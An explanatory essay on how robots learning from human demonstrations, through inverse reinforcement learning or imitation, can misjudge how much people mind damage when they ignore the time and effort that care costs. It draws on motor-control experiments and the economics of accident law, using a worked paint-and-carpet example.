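# What a robot can infer from the risks people accept when care costs them time and effort

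## Why careful people still spill, and how a robot learns from watching them

Robots can learn manual work from recordings of people doing it. Some methods copy the recorded movements. Others, known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infer what the person wanted from the movements and let the robot find its own way to achieve it. Both kinds of method have a problem when the work can do damage. People who carry paint or handle vases don't make accidents as unlikely as they could, because more care would take more time, effort and attention. A robot that doesn't account for this may conclude from ordinary haste that people don't care about the damage.

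Suppose a person carries an open tin of paint across a carpet at their usual pace and spills some on one crossing in fifty. Walking more slowly would reduce that to one in a hundred but add ten seconds to the crossing.

### One spill rate, several explanations

Care is anything the person does to make a spill or a break less likely, such as slowing down, gripping harder, watching the surface of the paint, or planning a route around the chair. The cost of care is the time, physical effort and attention that extra care takes. It falls on whoever takes the care, so it can differ between people, or between a person and a machine. The harm weight is how bad a spill would be for the person, in the same units as the cost of care. If they would give up an hour to undo a spill, their harm weight is an hour. The accepted risk is the probability of damage that remains at the level of care they choose.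 For this walker, that probability is one in fifty.

A robot can infer little about how much someone minds a spill from the accepted risk alone. In a hundred crossings, walking more slowly would take an extra thousand seconds, about seventeen minutes, and prevent one spill. Someone with an old carpet, for whom a spill is as bad as losing ten minutes, is better off keeping the usual pace. Someone with a good carpet might mind a spill as much as losing an hour, but be carrying a heavy tin that strains the arm more the longer it is held up. If the extra strain of a slow crossing is as unwelcome as another thirty seconds of delay, each slow crossing is as bad as a forty-second delay, and a hundred of them are worse than losing an hour. The usual pace is again the better choice, so both people walk at the same speed even though the second minds a spill six times as much.

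Risk attitude can produce the same pace. It describes how a person weighs an uncertain loss against a certain one of equal expected size, such as a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing an hour against the certain loss of thirty-six seconds. With a good carpet and a light tin, slowing down would be worth the time on average, yet someone who strongly prefers a gamble to a sure loss might still not slow down. That person may hate the stain as much as anyone, so risk attitude and harm weight need separate names. One spill in fifty could equally come from a walker whose bad knee rules out the slower pace, or from one who wrongly believes that the tin is steady.

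The halving is an assumption, but experiments with coffee support the idea behind it. *Walking with coffee* (Mayer and Krechetnikov, 2012) examines when a drink spills at various walking speeds and fill levels. *The cup-in-hand walk*, an explainer from the American Physical Society, describes how volunteers walked at between 0.5 and 2.5 metres per second, either concentrating on the cup or not. A light came on when the coffee, salted to conduct electricity, reached the rim. Most spills happened within the first seven to ten steps, and sooner when the walker accelerated quickly. Volunteers who concentrated on the cup accelerated more gently and got further before spilling.

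Paint is thicker than coffee and a tin is wider than a cup, so none of these figures applies to carrying paint over the carpet. But in both cases, an observer may not see all the care a person takes. Live Science's *Science Reveals How Not to Spill Your Coffee When Walking* gives the researchers' two explanations for why watching the cup helps: it tends to slow people down, and it damps the irregular sloshing. A stopwatch can measure the slowing but not the attention, which also takes effort.

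### From behaviour to preference

In machine learning, a reward is a number that measures how good a situation or an action is for whoever is acting. The walker's reward might include a large penalty for paint on the carpet and a small one for each second the walk takes. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in every situation, or the probability of each possible action. A demonstration is a record of the situations someone met and what they did in each. The person in the record is the demonstrator, and the system that draws conclusions from it is the learner.

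Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns a lot of it. This works well for chess, where a win counts as one and a loss as minus one. But for a job such as cleaning a table, it is often unclear what reward to write down, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and a closely related branch of econometrics. IRL instead infers the reward from demonstrations. The founding paper, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the problem as extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour.

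In the largest published application of this approach that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved their measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A traveller who accepts a longer road because it is safer makes much the same choice as someone who slows down for a carpet. But Google's recommendations go back to travellers, who lose time on a longer trip just as the people in the data did. A robot that carries paint does not have a human arm, so being careful may not take it the same time and effort as it takes a person.

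The word "optimal" in Ng and Russell's formulation is an assumption about how behaviour follows from preference. A learner needs an assumption of this kind, called a behavioural model, to infer preferences from footage of the crossing, which shows only the person's pace and an occasional spill. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that every IRL algorithm must make one. Without it, a learner could just as well conclude that the person wants to spill paint on the carpet but lacks the skill, and so fails forty-nine times in fifty.

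Assuming that people choose well rules out that reading, but the robot still can't tell the owner of the old carpet from the owner of the good carpet with the heavy tin, because both choose well and walk at the same speed. Skalse and Abate call a reward partially identifiable when several rewards fit the behaviour equally well, and they show that this is normally the case under most behavioural models.

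Most IRL methods rest on one of three such models. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists them as optimality, Boltzmann rationality (better options are likelier choices but not certain ones) and causal entropy maximisation, which keeps behaviour as random as the evidence allows. All three in effect assume that people choose well, with at most some noise, but they don't specify what the reward should depend on. If a learner assumes optimality and considers only rewards that depend on paint, it will conclude that a walker who could have slowed down but didn't cares nothing about the carpet.

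The behavioural model brings further assumptions, which often get little notice. Most IRL work assumes that the demonstrator is neutral about risk, although Skalse and Abate point out that people often are not. Another common assumption is that the demonstrator's probabilities match the real ones, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. The learner also has to know how the world responds to actions, and Skalse and Abate found that none of the three standard models is robust to mistakes about this. If a learner misjudges how much walking more slowly steadies the tin, it can misjudge how much the person cares about the carpet, even if everything else in its model is right.

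Skalse and Abate cite 2018 impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann for a learner that infers the reward and the behavioural model together from a single stream of data. If such a learner favours the simplest joint explanation, some degenerate explanations will always do as well as the true one. So part of the behavioural model, which links a person's pace to how much they care about the carpet, has to come from outside the footage.

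### Copying the pace or inferring the reason for it

Imitation learning avoids most of this. The learner takes pairs of situations and actions from the demonstrations and fits a policy that reproduces them, which is also called behavioural cloning. Rawat and Rust explain that this method doesn't require assuming the actions were optimal. An imitating robot would cross the carpet at the person's pace without needing to estimate the carpet's value.

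IRL can also be used for imitation. Skalse and Abate observe that it then hardly matters whether the inferred preferences are the true ones, as long as they help the robot reproduce the behaviour. A mistaken harm weight can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. If a robot were built like a person and care took it the same time and effort, it could wrongly infer that nobody minds a stain and still walk at an acceptable speed.

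The mistake shows up when the body or the costs change. Ng and Russell preferred rewards to policies for this reason, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a plain-language introduction to IRL, quotes them calling the reward the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Rawat and Rust describe 2018 work by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged ant learned to walk by an imitation method, then failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. The ant developed a new crawling gait when it was instead given a reward inferred in a form that did not depend on the original body.

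The guarantee behind that second method applies only to deterministic worlds where rewards depend solely on the state of the world and not on the action taken. Wet paint on a carpet is part of the state, but the strain and attention needed to hold a tin steady belong to the action. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a person who weighs the risk of a spill against that effort. The learner still has to separate the two, because the robot should adopt the weight the person gives to harm but not the weight they give to their own effort.

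Liu and Song (2026) note in *BATCH* that people and robots doing the same task can differ substantially in speed, timing and actions, and that adding poorly matched human recordings can worsen a robot's performance. *Traj2Action* (2025), which trains robots on human hand movements, got its best results by sampling the human motion three times as often as the robot's, because people moved much faster. *XIRL* (2021), an IRL method for learning from agents with different bodies, also had to handle demonstrators that took very different lengths of time to do the same task.

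Pace also reflects things unrelated to care or the object. In many robot demonstrations, a human operator steers the robot remotely. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* that the pace often depends more on the operator than on the task. Novices hesitate, and robots trained on their demonstrations learn to move slowly too. Moon and colleagues gave the demonstrations the timing of faster demonstrators and added a controller that slows the arm only where its physical limits require it. These changes cut the time a robot needed to stack cups from 6.02 to 3.50 seconds, and it succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, as often as before. In that task, at least, the slower pace had no visible safety benefit.

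*EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) makes a case for copying the human pace. It treats the tempo of human demonstrations as "task-appropriate" and uses it to set the robot's speed in each phase of a job. In one of its two tasks, the robot had to move a block with a small tower on top. The robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials when trained at the original robot timing, in 5 when trained at four times that speed, and in 17 when trained with timing derived from people, which was also slightly faster than the original. In the other task, which used a rope and had nothing that could topple, the same method made the robot more than two and a half times as fast. Human timing evidently carries some information about where haste is dangerous, though twenty trials per task is a small number.

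The robot only partly adopted the human pace, however. Oh and colleagues compare the lengths of phases in recorded frames, but the people were recorded at about twenty frames a second and the robot at about ten, so the robot-to-human ratio is roughly half that of the real durations. Their speed-up factor of about 1.2 for the later phases with the tower would then mean that the people moved about 2.4 times as fast as the robot did in its original demonstrations, so the robot achieved its good results at a pace well below theirs. The method also never slows a robot below its original pace, even when the comparison gives a slower one. If a good carpet made people slower than the robot, the robot would not learn that caution.

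Methods that learn a reward from video also lose this information. According to *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026), the most common method applies a fixed penalty to every frame until the task is done. Time then counts the same whoever is acting, so a person who slows down near the carpet seems to be wasting it. The video collections generally contain only successes, so the spills are missing as well. Verghese and Atkeson reward the robot when objects move as they moved in human hands, which puts the outcome ahead of the gestures. But their score compares only the direction of movement at each step, so it loses most of the evidence in the person's pace.

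The robot has to decide what the person's pace implies about the carpet, though recordings of the two owners may be identical. Suppose that its arm does not tire and that ten extra seconds make almost no difference to its work or to anyone waiting. If it learned from the owner of the old carpet, a brisk crossing does little harm. If it learned from the owner of the good carpet, who hurried only because the tin was heavy, it should go more slowly than the person it watched.

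## How people trade time and effort against spills and drops

The two carpet owners walk at the same pace because each gives up some safety to save time or effort. This explanation assumes that people make such trades, which spill rates alone can't confirm. A better test would keep the damage from a spill the same, change how much time or effort care takes, and record whether people become more or less careful. Motor control researchers have run nearly this test with a virtual cup of coffee.

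### A ball in a cup

Sloshing coffee is difficult to model, so Dagmar Sternad and her colleagues at Northeastern University replaced it with a ball. The participant holds the handle of a robotic arm and slides it sideways. A screen shows a shallow cup moving with the hand and a ball rolling inside it, while the arm's motors reproduce the ball's push. If the ball passes the rim, it falls out and the attempt fails. The computer models the ball as a weight swinging from a moving cart, so the researchers always know how close it is to falling out.

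Hasson, Shen and Sternad (2012), in *Energy margins in dynamic object manipulation*, express this closeness as an energy margin:

energy margin = (escape energy − ball energy) / escape energy

The margin depends on the ball's speed as well as its height, because a ball at the bottom of the cup may be moving fast enough to leave it. In the set-up, the rim was about six centimetres above the bottom. If the cup moves steadily, a ball at rest halfway up has a margin of 0.5. A ball rolling through the bottom at about 0.8 metres per second relative to the cup has the same margin, since that speed would carry it halfway up. At 1.1 metres per second it would just reach the rim, so the margin is zero. Speeding up or braking the cup also throws the ball towards one side, and the full formula adds a term for this to both energies. A negative margin means that the ball will escape unless the person changes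 the cup's motion in time.

A safety margin is the measured distance between what a person does and the point of failure. It can be measured on every crossing, whereas a count of drops doesn't show how close the successful crossings came to failure. The margin alone doesn't give the probability of a drop, because a margin that is ample for someone with steady hands may be too small for someone whose hands shake.

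### Paying people to hurry

Hasson and colleagues divided eighteen young adults into two groups of nine, with one person taking part in both. Everyone moved the cup 40 centimetres, 300 times. One group had to take exactly two seconds and earned points for good timing. The other had to move as fast as possible, earning nothing for a two-second crossing and the full 100 points for a 1.5-second one. Losing the ball took away 100 points in both groups.

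The fast group cut its average time from 2.01 to 1.54 seconds and lost the ball in about 19 per cent of attempts, compared with about 2 per cent in the two-second group. Margins shrank with practice in the fast group and grew in the two-second group. The person who did both tasks followed each group's pattern in turn.

The harm weight in points was the same for everyone, but the accepted risk differed almost tenfold. A rough calculation shows why the fast group's extra drops could be worthwhile. At two seconds per crossing, its members would have earned nothing for a successful crossing and, at the other group's drop rate, lost an average of two points per attempt. Dropping the ball in 19 of 100 attempts loses an average of 19 points per attempt, but the total is still better if each successful crossing earns more than about 21 points. The group's final average time was close to the time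 that earned 100 points. A learner given only the drop rates would infer that these people minded losing the ball far less than the others did.

This is the most direct evidence here that accepted risk depends on how much time and effort care takes. However, the experimenters told the fast group to hurry, so some of the effect may come from obedience rather than from weighing points. The two-second group did not choose its pace either, and could only find a safer way of moving within the fixed time. *Novel Platform for Quantitative Assessment of Functional Object Interactions After Stroke* (Nayeem, Sohn and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless cites the experiment as showing that young adults reduce the risk when "unconstrained by time".

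The two-second target was, however, based on a pace that people chose freely. In a pilot, Hasson and colleagues asked people to carry the cup at a comfortable speed without losing the ball, and gave them no points or information about their times. After some practice, people settled at close to two seconds, even though nothing rewarded speed or stopped them from going much more slowly.

People slow down somewhat when there is something to lose. In the cup experiments of *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback*, movements took longer when the ball could slide about inside the cup, and participants lost it in only 56 of 2,200 attempts. The evidence from real containers is harder to interpret. In *Characterization of normative hand movements during two functional upper limb tasks* (Valevicius, Boser and colleagues, 2018), twenty people lifted soft cups filled with beads over a partition.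 Carrying a cup took longer than reaching for it, but caution may not be the reason, because carrying a box of pasta also took longer than reaching for it, and the hand had further to go with the box than without it. Participants made errors in 11 per cent of trials with the cups and 4 per cent with the box, but more than half of the cup errors were hesitations over the order of the movements, so the difference is weak evidence about spilling.

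### The grip on a fragile object

Grip force is a second way to measure care, and this kind of care mostly takes effort. An object held between finger and thumb slips when friction can no longer support the load, which is the object's weight plus the force needed to speed it up or slow it down. Córdova Bulens, du Bois de Dunilac and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Instrumented Object to Study Dexterous Object Manipulation*, calculate the smallest safe grip by dividing the load by the coefficient of friction between skin and surface. Any grip force beyond that is the safety margin.

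Córdova Bulens and colleagues asked ten people to move a 300-gram instrument up and down for twenty seconds at a time. On average, people gripped with 4.6 newtons more than the smallest safe force, roughly the weight of a 470-gram object, with a standard deviation between people of 2.6 newtons. Grip force often began at 10 to 12 newtons and fell to about 8 by the end of the twenty seconds. It also fell over the fifteen trials, while the load stayed the same. The researchers suggest that people either adjusted to the object or grew tired. The difference matters to a robot learning from them, because people who adjusted had found that they didn't need the extra force, while for people who grew tired the same care took more effort.

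*Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* (Willemet, Huloux and Wiertlewski, 2022) cites earlier research showing that people grip 10 to 20 per cent harder than the minimum, depending on how unpredictable the forces are. The averages from the 300-gram instrument imply a much larger excess, very roughly 60 to 140 per cent, probably partly because people were shaking an unfamiliar device. Studies also define the margin differently. In their own experiment, Willemet and colleagues express it as a share of the load that friction could support, so a grip of twice the minimum counts as a margin of 50 per cent and not 100. A robot that based its idea of normal human caution on one of these estimates could be several times too careful or too careless by the other.

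Willemet and colleagues give three reasons for not squeezing harder: muscles tire, fragile objects break, and a tight grip makes it difficult to turn an object in the hand. Fatigue is part of the effort that care takes, but the risk of breakage is not. Someone who holds a thin-walled vase lightly may be accepting a slightly higher chance of dropping it to avoid crushing it. A robot that inferred indifference from the light grip would then be mistaking care for a lack of it.

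Some evidence suggests that people also use extra effort to be precise when they can't take more time. Takagi, Kambara and Koike (2019), in *Increase in Grasp Force Reflects a Desire to Improve Movement Precision*, had ten men move a handle along an on-screen track that was either 8 or 0.8 centimetres wide. Each movement had to take about a second on both tracks. On the narrow track, the men gripped harder and strayed an average of 0.17 centimetres from their usual path, compared with 0.23 on the wide one. In a second experiment, a robot pushed the hand further off course whenever it strayed. Grip rose over the first few attempts and stayed high on occasional attempts when the researchers had switched the push off without warning, so the men were tightening their grip in advance and not in reaction to the push. Nothing could fall or break in either experiment, so the results show that people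 will use effort to gain precision, but not how much they would use to avoid breaking something.

Takagi and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people pinched harder when outside forces varied more. Hadjiosif and Smith (2015) found in *Flexible Control of Safety Margins for Action Based on Environmental Variability* that grip responds about three times as strongly to the standard deviation of the load as to its average, as if people kept a margin of three standard deviations against a slip. If the load follows a bell curve, that margin leaves about a one in 740 chance of a slip.

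A simple model shows how little such a margin reveals about the harm weight. Let L be the harm weight of a drop, c the effort of each extra unit of grip, and σ the standard deviation of the grip needed. Someone who adds a margin m pays c × m in effort and faces a loss of L multiplied by the chance of a slip. The total is smallest when

m = σ √(2 ln(L / (σ c √(2π))))

A margin of three standard deviations is the best choice when L, the harm weight, is about 226 times σ × c. If the object becomes twice as precious, so that L doubles, the best margin grows by only 7 per cent, because in the tail of a bell curve a little extra grip removes a lot of risk. If instead the load becomes twice as variable, the margin grows by 84 per cent. Doubling L has a larger effect on the accepted risk, which falls from one in 740 to about one in 1,600, but an observer would need thousands of lifts to tell those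 two rates apart. The model's assumption that effort rises in proportion to grip is surely too simple, but any learner that relies on margins will have some version of this difficulty in inferring the harm weight.

### What another second costs

People move less accurately when they move faster, even when nothing can break. By Fitts's law, known since the 1950s, the time people need to hit a target rises by a fixed amount each time the target's width halves. One reason, which Hasson and colleagues mention, is that fast movements need stronger muscle activity, which is more variable. Slowing down also saves effort, at least up to a point, because gentler acceleration takes less force. If people cared only about accuracy and effort, they would move much more slowly than they do, so they must also care about saving time.

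Berret and Jean (2016), in *Why Don't We Move Slower?*, estimate that price from movements people make at their own pace. They assume that a movement lasting T seconds has a total cost of

G(T) + E(T)

where G is the cost of the time and E the cost of the effort. The best duration is the one at which a further moment of delay costs exactly as much as the effort it saves. Berret and Jean therefore assume a formula for effort, work out how much a slightly slower movement would have saved, and take the result as the price of time at that duration. Movements over different distances take different times, which lets them trace the price over a range of durations. This procedure, inverse optimal control, is a close relative of IRL.

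For reaching movements, the estimated penalty for each extra instant climbs steeply at first, peaks and then declines slowly, so the total penalty for time follows an S-shaped curve. For the quick jumps that eyes make between objects, the total penalty rises ever more slowly, as it would if people discounted a reward according to how long they had to wait for it. Both results depend on the assumed formula for effort. If the formula overstates how much effort people save by moving slowly, the estimated penalty for time is too high by the same amount.

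Shadmehr, Huang and Ahmed (2016), in *A Representation of Effort in Decision-Making and Motor Control*, measured the effort instead, as the energy the body uses in reaching. They found that very fast and very slow reaches both use more energy than those at some speed in between. In their model, the value of a movement is

(reward − energy) / (1 + γT)

where γ says how quickly value fades with time. Because of this fading, a reward can make it worthwhile to move faster than the most economical speed. Their measurements also fit the owner of the good carpet, for whom a slow crossing with a heavy tin isn't restful. Past a certain point, going more slowly costs both time and energy.

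Neither model has a term for damage. For someone carrying paint, the total cost would also include L × p(T), where p(T) is the chance of a spill when the crossing takes T seconds. The person should slow down until another second costs as much as the harm it prevents:

G′(T) + E′(T) = −L × p′(T)

The dashes stand for the change per extra second. To infer L from a person's pace, a learner needs to know how much the person values time, how effort changes with each extra second, and how slowing down affects spills. None of the experiments described here measured all three in the same people. Hasson and colleagues considered fitting such a cost function to their cup data but decided against it. They expected effort, smoothness and points all to matter, and pointed out that each added term brings a free parameter, which is bound to improve the fit.

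The definition of effort matters too. In a version of the cup task from *Preparing to move* (Nayeem, Bazzi and colleagues, 2021), people could first jiggle the cup for as long as they liked, then moved it back and forth in time with a metronome for fifteen seconds. Over 120 attempts, the eleven people in the analysis increased their average force on the handle from 5.2 to 6.3 newtons. If people simply minimised force, it should have fallen or stayed the same with practice.

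The extra force seems to have made the motion of the ball and cup more predictable. With practice, people started with the ball further to one side, and ball and cup settled into a regular rhythm after about two seconds instead of six. Nayeem and colleagues suggest that this reduces the need for corrections along the way. Those corrections presumably take attention, which force on a handle doesn't measure. People also cut their preparation time from about fifteen seconds to five, although nobody was hurrying them. These results count against the idea that people minimise physical effort, but leave open whether they minimise the total time, effort and attention that care takes.

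### Margins that grow with skill

In the same experiment, Nayeem and colleagues defined risk as one minus the energy margin, and this measure rose from 0.41 to 0.49 between the first and last attempts. They conclude that people made failure more likely, but most of the lost balls came in the first third of the attempts. People who can predict the ball's motion may be able to let it swing closer to the rim and still lose it less often. If so, a smaller margin doesn't mean they accepted more risk.

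In the two-second group of the 2012 study, everyone had the same time and the same penalty, but people whose movements remained variable enlarged their margins more than those who became steady. This is what we would expect if they all minded a drop equally and knew how steady their own hands were. The pattern rests on only seven people, because Hasson and colleagues excluded two who had adopted an unusually forceful style.

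In *Safety margins in older adults increase with improved control*, Hasson and Sternad (2014) compared that group with ten people aged 65 to 80. Each person attempted the two-second crossing 240 times. The researchers again excluded the two unusual young adults from the statistics, along with one older adult who did very poorly. The older adults dropped the ball more often, and their margins were smaller and more variable. With practice their margins grew by about 30 per cent, almost entirely in the first half of the session, and their drop rate fell by more than half. The young adults' margins grew by about 7 per cent, and by the end they hardly ever dropped the ball.

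A learner that read margins as preferences would infer that older adults mind losing the ball less than young adults do, and that 120 attempts made them care more. Hasson and Sternad instead attribute the older adults' smaller margins to poorer control of the ball. Their timing was also less accurate, and it improved along with their control. Earlier studies used a rigid block, whose load is easy to predict, and found that older people grip harder than young people and keep a larger margin against slipping. From those results, the same learner would infer that older people care more than young people about dropping a block.

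Skill can also affect how much time and effort care takes, though. The researchers chose two seconds because young adults found it comfortable, and they fixed the time so that nobody could spill less by slowing down. Hasson and Sternad point out that in daily life an older person could move more slowly, choose a deeper cup or put a lid on it. Given those options, older people might take longer and close some of the gap in spills. An observer who saw them spill about as rarely as young people but take longer could easily conclude that they cared more about the coffee.

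## What a learner gets wrong when it ignores or misjudges the cost of care

A learner that has the wrong figure for the cost of care will also infer the wrong harm weight. A model that economists developed to study accident law gives the size and direction of the error.

### The best amount of care

In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He ruled that someone who doesn't take a precaution is liable if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the injury it would cause.

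This test suits a precaution that people either take or don't take. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that the barge was such a case, because the attendant was either aboard or not. But a person carrying a tin of paint can walk a little more slowly. For precautions that come in degrees, economists compare the cost of each extra bit of care with how much it reduces expected damage.

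*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of an accident that does 100 units of harm. Its probability is 15 per cent with no care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 per cent, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 per cent. The cost of care plus the expected harm is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so moderate care is best even though it leaves a 10 per cent chance of an accident.

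Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, also states the model in general form. The best level of care is the one that minimises x + p(x)h, where x is the money or effort spent on care, h is the harm, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls more and more slowly as care increases. For the paint, it is easier to measure care in extra seconds. If each second costs the person c_H and a spill has harm weight L, the person minimises

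c_H x + p(x) L, with p(x) = p0 e^(−kx)

Here p0 is the risk without extra care, and k is the rate at which care reduces it. The exponential is a convenient assumption and doesn't come from measurements of paint. One more second costs c_H and reduces the expected damage by k × p(x) × L. Setting these equal gives

accepted risk = c_H / (kL)

x = (1/k) ln(k p0 L / c_H)

Suppose the risk of a spill is 20 per cent without extra care, and each second of extra care removes about 5 per cent of the remaining risk (k = 0.05). Suppose also that a spill is as bad as losing $10 and a second of care costs the person one cent. The best choice is 46 seconds of extra care, which leaves a 2 per cent risk. The care costs $0.46 and the expected damage is $0.20, so the total is $0.66 a trip.

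The starting risk affects how long the person takes but not the risk they accept. If a fuller tin doubled p0, they would take 14 seconds longer and still spill on one trip in fifty.

Hand's test would justify too much care if it were applied to all of a person's care at once. Compared with taking no care, 92 seconds costs $0.92 and prevents $1.98 of expected damage, so it passes the test. But the last 46 of those seconds cost $0.46 and prevent only $0.18. Harvard's *legal theory*, an introduction to the economics of law, tells courts to avoid this mistake by considering the marginal costs and benefits of precautions. A learner should do the same, because a person who stops at 46 seconds has rejected only the next second of care.

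### A robot that assumes its own costs

Suppose a tireless robot carries the paint instead, and a second of care costs it c_R = $0.001, a tenth of what it costs the person. (This ignores the time of anyone waiting for the paint.) With the same carpet and k, the robot should take 92 seconds and accept a risk of 0.2 per cent.

An own-cost learner assumes that care costs the person what it costs the robot. It sees a 2 per cent spill rate, puts $0.001 into the formula in place of $0.01, and infers a harm weight of

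c_R / (k × 0.02) = $1

In general, it infers L × c_R / c_H. The ratio of the two costs is the size of the error, and it doesn't depend on the exponential. The learner believes that the person minimises the left side of this equation:

c_R x + p(x) × (c_R / c_H) L = (c_R / c_H) × [c_H x + p(x) L]

The right side is what the person really minimises, multiplied by a constant, so the same amount of care minimises both sides, whatever the shape of p(x).

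When the robot then plans its own crossing with a harm weight of $1 and a cost of $0.001 per second, it takes 46 seconds and spills on 2 per cent of trips, exactly as the person did. It has put every harm weight at a tenth of its true value, but comparing its behaviour with the demonstrations won't reveal the error. More demonstrations of the same kind won't help, because the robot will also correctly predict the person's care with fuller tins, rougher floors and more expensive carpets.

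| | Extra care | Spill risk | Cost of care | Expected damage | Total per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 46 s | 2% | $0.460 | $0.200 | $0.660 |
| Robot that knows L is $10 | 92 s | 0.2% | $0.092 | $0.020 | $0.112 |
| Robot that infers L is $1, by its own estimate | 46 s | 2% | $0.046 | $0.020 | $0.066 |
| The same robot, at the true L | 46 s | 2% | $0.046 | $0.200 | $0.246 |

The robot's trips already cost more than twice what they would with the right harm weight, but this only becomes visible when the robot has a choice that the demonstrations didn't include. Suppose someone offers a spill-proof lid for $0.10 a trip, which makes extra care unnecessary. A robot with the right harm weight should use the lid, because it saves the $0.112 that care and spills would otherwise cost. The mistaken robot estimates a saving of only $0.066 and refuses. Because its trips really cost $0.246,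 refusing the lid loses the owner almost 15 cents each time. The person, whose own care and spills cost $0.66, would pay for the lid, which the learner's model would not have predicted.

The robot will also make bad trades between different kinds of damage. If someone has told it that a scratch on the door frame costs $3, it will prefer spilling paint to scratching the frame, though the spill is more than three times as bad. It will still rank carpets correctly against each other, provided it learned about all of them by watching people take care.

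The mistaken robot may also carry paint too often. Shavell distinguishes how carefully people do something from how often they do it, and points out that the cost of each additional trip should include both the care taken and the damage still expected despite that care. The robot estimates that a trip costs $0.066, so it will fetch paint for a job worth $0.10 to the owner, who loses about $0.15 on average as a result.

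A robot for which care is more expensive makes the opposite error. Suppose each second of care costs $0.05 because the robot is a costly machine with other work to do. It should take only 14 seconds of extra care and accept a 10 per cent risk, for a total cost of $1.69 a trip. If it assumes that the person's time costs the same as its own, it infers a harm weight of $50 and again copies the person's 46 seconds, at a real cost of $2.50. It estimates the cost of the trip at $3.30, so it will buy a lid for $2 that isn't worth the money. Without a lid, it will refuse a trip that is worth $3 to the owner.

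### A learner with no cost of care

An own-cost learner can at least explain why people don't take even more care. A cost-blind learner can't, because its model of the person contains only p(x) × L. If L is positive, another second of care always reduces the expected harm a little and has no downside in this model, so the person should keep slowing down for as long as they can. Stopping at 46 seconds contradicts that prediction equally whether the harm weight is $10 or $10,000.

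A harm weight of zero fits the person's choice, but it would fit any choice, because in a model where care costs nothing, someone indifferent to spills has no reason to prefer one amount of care to another. To keep a positive L, the learner must assume that the person could not have taken more than 46 seconds or that they chose badly. If it allows for noisy choice, it may infer that the person likes spills when most of the options in its model are safer than the one they chose.

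A person who wanted spills would take no extra care, but a person with ordinary preferences may take none either. With the numbers above, anyone who minds a spill less than losing $1 should take no extra care, because even the first second costs more than it saves. A learner that ignores the cost of care can't distinguish such a person from someone who wants spills.

It is also dangerous for the robot to act on the conclusion that the person is indifferent. If it sets L to zero and has any reason to save time, it will take no extra care and spill on one trip in five, ten times as often as the person it watched, with expected damage of $2 a trip. The own-cost learner's mistake looks mild by comparison, because it makes the same error about costs when it interprets the person and when it plans for itself, and the two errors largely cancel out on the original task.

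### When the error becomes a risk attitude

Sometimes the robot knows the harm weight in advance, perhaps because the owner has told it that cleaning the carpet costs $10. An own-cost learner then expects 92 seconds of care and sees 46. It can't explain the difference by lowering L, so if its model has room for risk attitude, it will use that instead. The person's behaviour fits if they minimise

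c_R x + w p(x) L, with w = c_R / c_H = 0.1

The person seems to treat a 2 per cent risk as 0.2 per cent. With the expensive robot's cost of $0.05 per second, w would be 5, and the same person would seem to treat 2 per cent as 10 per cent. The person is actually neutral about risk, but the first learner would conclude that they seek it and the second that they avoid it.

If the robot adopts the supposed taste for gambling, it behaves just as it did with a harm weight of $1, taking 46 seconds and refusing the lid. If it keeps the harm weight of $10 and weighs risks neutrally, it handles the carpet correctly. But it may still rely on the false risk attitude when it advises the person or predicts their choices in other risky situations. Someone neutral about risk would pay up to $20 to avoid a 2 per cent chance of losing $1,000. A robot that underestimated the cost of care would expect this person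 to pay no more than $2, while one that overestimated it would expect them to pay up to $100.

Several inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate a person's risk attitude instead of making the usual assumption that the person is risk-neutral. Whether such a method avoids the error depends on how it treats the time and effort that care takes.

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) represents risk attitude as a curve that converts a person's total reward into utility. A straight line means neutrality, a curve that flattens as rewards rise means risk aversion, and one that steepens means risk-seeking. The method learns the curve from a reward that is already given. That reward can include the cost of care, because it may depend on the action, but someone has to supply the figure beforehand. If they supply the robot's figure, the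 curve has to compensate for the error. To explain the 46 seconds, the curve would have to be risk-seeking, with a $10 loss reducing the person's utility only about as much as a $1 loss would at the rate they value small costs.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that behaviour in a single environment can fit several curves, which can lead to different predictions in a new one. They also prove that a learner could identify the curve if it saw the person's best choices in every possible environment. That guarantee assumes the reward is right in each environment, so it doesn't help a learner that gets the cost of care wrong in all of them.

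When fifteen people were asked what they would do at each point in a five-step decision problem about money, ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned. The utility model allows for this, but standard IRL models don't. But in manual work, the past can also matter because people get tired, and a learner that ignores fatigue could mistake its effects for a change in how people handle risk.

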